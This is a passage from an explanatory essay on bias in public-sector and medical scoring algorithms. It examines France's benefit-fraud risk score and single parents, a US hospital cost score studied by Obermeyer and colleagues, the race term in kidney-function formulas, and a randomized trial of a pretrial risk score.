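| Top 1% of scores, old model | 49% |

The redesign therefore changed very little for single parents. The committee also saw little change for most other groups it examined, and the agency agreed, according to Cnaf's *Séance du comité d’éthique sur les usages des données, des algorithmes* (2025). The opponents' brief cites the same internal study as evidence that households with a member from outside the EU are also over-represented at the top, although nationality is not an input.

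Single parents can make up a larger share of the top scores than of the overpayments even if the scores are accurate. Suppose that single parents head 160 of 1,000 households, and that 10% of these households have several risk factors, compared with 2% of the other 840. If the households with several risk factors get the top scores, that group would contain 16 single-parent households and about 17 others. Single parents would be nearly half of the group because selecting only the highest scores magnifies the difference between single parents and other households.

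Checking more people would reduce this effect. The working group expected single parents to make up about half of those checked if the agency checked the top 1% of households, and 40% to 43% if it checked the top 5%. The wider checks would be fairer by that measure, but the number of single parents checked would rise from about 69,000 to at least 276,000.

### Whether over-representation is discrimination

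The agency says the model targets errors rather than types of people. Some benefits depend on income and family circumstances that change often, and people who receive several of them have more chances to make a mistake. The agency argues that it cannot leave out economic circumstances, because they determine what most people are owed. The alternative would be to check people at random. The agency also points out that inspectors who chose cases without a score might be biased themselves.

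The agency adds that the score has a limited role. It led to about 160,000 checks in 2024, or 6.5% of those staff carried out on documents or in person. An inspector decides whether to open a check, and a check can also reveal that the agency has paid someone too little. Committee members asked why the model targets only overpayments. The agency replied that people or its own staff eventually correct 90% of underpayments but only 40% of overpayments.

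How far inspectors use their own judgement is disputed. Under the old model, 37% of households that scored 0.9 or more had no check within a year, which suggests that a high score did not automatically lead to a check. But according to the working group's minutes, inspectors see cases in order of score and check almost everyone in the top 1%. In *Mémoire en réplique*, an earlier brief for the opponents, Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh objects that the 37% figure mixes different kinds of check and different local offices.

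The opponents' lawyers used the new code within 15 days of its publication, so openness made the score easier to contest. However, one of the arguments they drew from it is weak. They treat an odds ratio above 1 for a characteristic linked to family or poverty as a sign of direct discrimination, but the ratio only compares one category with a baseline the designers chose. If households that earn twice the minimum wage have a ratio of 0.5 relative to a lower-income baseline, making the higher earners the baseline would give the lower-income households a ratio of 2 without changing any household's score.

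One argument in the working group's minutes depends on the same arbitrary choice. According to the minutes, 98% of single parents fall into a category called "other situations", which adds no risk because its odds ratio is 1. But the ratio is 1 only because the category is the baseline. The minutes also contain a better argument, that the category covers 68% of all households and does not separate single parents from the rest. Although every weight in the model is public, even the experts on the committee found this grouping hard to follow, and they recommended that the agency explain it or change it.

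The argument about indirect discrimination is stronger, and it rests on the counts by group. Under French law, an organisation must justify a neutral rule once there is evidence that the rule puts a protected group at a disadvantage. The Defender of Rights, an independent public authority, told the court in October 2025 that the agency had not provided enough information to show that checking some protected groups more was necessary and appropriate. La Quadrature du Net (2026), the digital rights group leading the case, said this opinion confirmed serious discrimination. In the passages its lawyers quote, the Defender found only that the agency had failed to prove the absence of indirect discrimination.

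Fifteen organisations asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to ban the score in October 2024, and ten more had joined the case by January 2026. The court had not ruled by the end of that month, when the written stage was due to close, and the organisations expected a hearing in the spring. Cnaf's *Bilan 2025 de la prévention et de la lutte contre la fraude* (2026) shows that the agency was still using the new model in April and presenting it as more transparent.

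In France, the counts showed the unequal pattern, but the agency and its critics disagreed about whether it was a fault, and the redesign largely preserved it. The records are not enough to settle the disagreement, partly because the agency had not yet reported whom inspectors checked under the new model. The working group also asked for the same analysis by nationality and disability.

### A health score with the wrong target

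The French dispute is partly about the target, since a model built to detect overpayments is not designed to find people who receive too little. The choice of target caused a measurable bias in a commercial score that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. The score predicted how much each patient would cost in the coming year, and race was not an input. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined the scores and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one large hospital.

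The score worked as its makers intended, in that Black and white patients with the same score went on to have similar costs. But among patients whose scores were just high enough to qualify automatically for the programme, Black patients had 26% more chronic conditions (4.8 on average, compared with 3.8). This happened because Black patients received less care, and so cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of conditions. If the hospital had chosen patients by illness instead, Black patients would have made up 46.5% of those who qualified, rather than 17.7%.

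The researchers then trained three models on the same kind of data, each with a different target, and looked at who scored in the top 3%.

| What the model predicted | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost, such as emergency visits | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% |

The researchers also worked with the company that made the score. In the company's national data on 3.7 million patients, Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. Making the score predict a combination of cost and health reduced this gap by 84%.

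A test of the score's accuracy or calibration would have missed this bias, because both compare predictions with costs. The model's makers never hid that it predicted cost, and reading the model would have revealed this, but not that cost understated Black patients' needs. The researchers found the bias only because they had a second measure of need and compared it across groups. They also recognised the cause and found a correction that worked on past records. The study does not show whether the correction worked in hospitals, or how much the extra care would have improved the health of the patients who missed it.

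### A race term that anyone could read

Doctors use the level of creatinine, a waste product in the blood, to estimate how well a patient's kidneys work. The standard American formula from 2009 used creatinine, age and sex, and multiplied the result by 1.159 if the patient was Black. A formula from 1999 had a similar term. The designers added these terms because Black participants in their studies had, on average, more creatinine in their blood than other participants whose kidneys worked equally well.

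The race term could delay a transplant. American patients who are not yet on dialysis can start building up waiting time once their estimated kidney function falls to 20. A patient with an estimate of 18 would qualify, but if she was Black, the formula raised her estimate to 20.9, which was too high. Two patients with the same blood test result, age and sex could therefore join the queue at different times because of their race.

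Every laboratory that used the formula could see the race term, but for years most doctors thought this correction made the estimates more accurate. In 2021, a joint task force of the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology recommended a new formula without race. The American transplant network barred hospitals from using the race term the following year, and from January 2023 it required them to restore the waiting time that Black patients had lost. Neergaard (2024) reported for the Associated Press, in *A biased test kept thousands of Black people from getting a kidney transplant*, that more than 14,300 people had been credited with an average of two years of waiting time, and that over 2,800 of them had since received a transplant.

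The formula's simplicity made this remedy much easier. A hospital could take an old blood test, recalculate the estimate without the race term and find the date when the patient should have qualified. To do the same with a complex model, the hospital would need to have kept the exact version it used and every input.

The new formula also has errors. *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race* (Inker et al., 2021) compared estimates with direct measurements of kidney function in 4,050 people. The table shows the median error, with a plus sign for estimates that were too high.

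| Formula | Black patients | Other patients |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 formula | +3.7 | +0.5 |
| 2009 formula without its race term | −7.1 | +0.5 |
| New formula, fitted without race | −3.6 | +3.9 |

The old formula overestimated Black patients' kidney function. The new one slightly underestimates it and slightly overestimates everyone else's. The difference between the groups' errors grew from 3.2 to 7.5 points, so the new formula is less fair by that measure. It is fairer in that patients with the same test result, age and sex get the same estimate. An estimate that is too low also helps a patient who needs a transplant, though it might lead a doctor to withhold a useful drug.

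It took more than twenty years from the first formula for all four steps to work for the waiting list. The records show how many people received a transplant after the correction, but not how many of them would have received one without it.

### A trial with and without the score

The Public Safety Assessment is a points score that judges in many American courts see when they decide whether to release someone before trial. It uses nine facts about the person's age, current charge and criminal history. The weights are public, and race and gender are not inputs. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) analysed a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that randomly determined whether the judge would see the score in each case. Because the assignment was random, any systematic difference in decisions between the two groups of cases must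 come from the score.

Across 1,891 cases, the score had little overall effect. About a quarter of the people arrested had to pay cash bail whether or not the judge saw the score, and any racial gap in the decisions changed little. There were some signs that the score led to more lenient decisions for women and stricter ones for men it rated as risky, which would have widened the gap between women and men.

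A trial of this size could miss a moderate effect. With cash bail in a quarter of cases, the margin of error for the overall difference is about four percentage points. For Black people alone, who accounted for a little under half of the cases, it is about six. The finding on race is therefore consistent with no effect or with one that would matter to many people in a busy court. The trial compared a readable score with no score, so it cannot show whether judges would have responded differently to an opaque score.

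In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) used the same trial and found that the score did not significantly improve the accuracy of decisions. The judge's decisions differed from the score's recommendations in about 30% of cases when the judge had not seen them, and in about 25% when the judge had. This resembles the laboratory experiments in which advice changed people's decisions without making them better at recognizing when the advice was wrong.

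Ben-Michael and colleagues estimated that following the score automatically would have produced worse decisions than the judge made, and that the score recommended unnecessary cash bail more often for non-white people than for white people. The third step therefore worked to some extent, since the judge could overrule the score and often did. But the judge also made better decisions than the score without seeing it, so the trial provides no evidence that being able to read the score helped anyone spot its faults.
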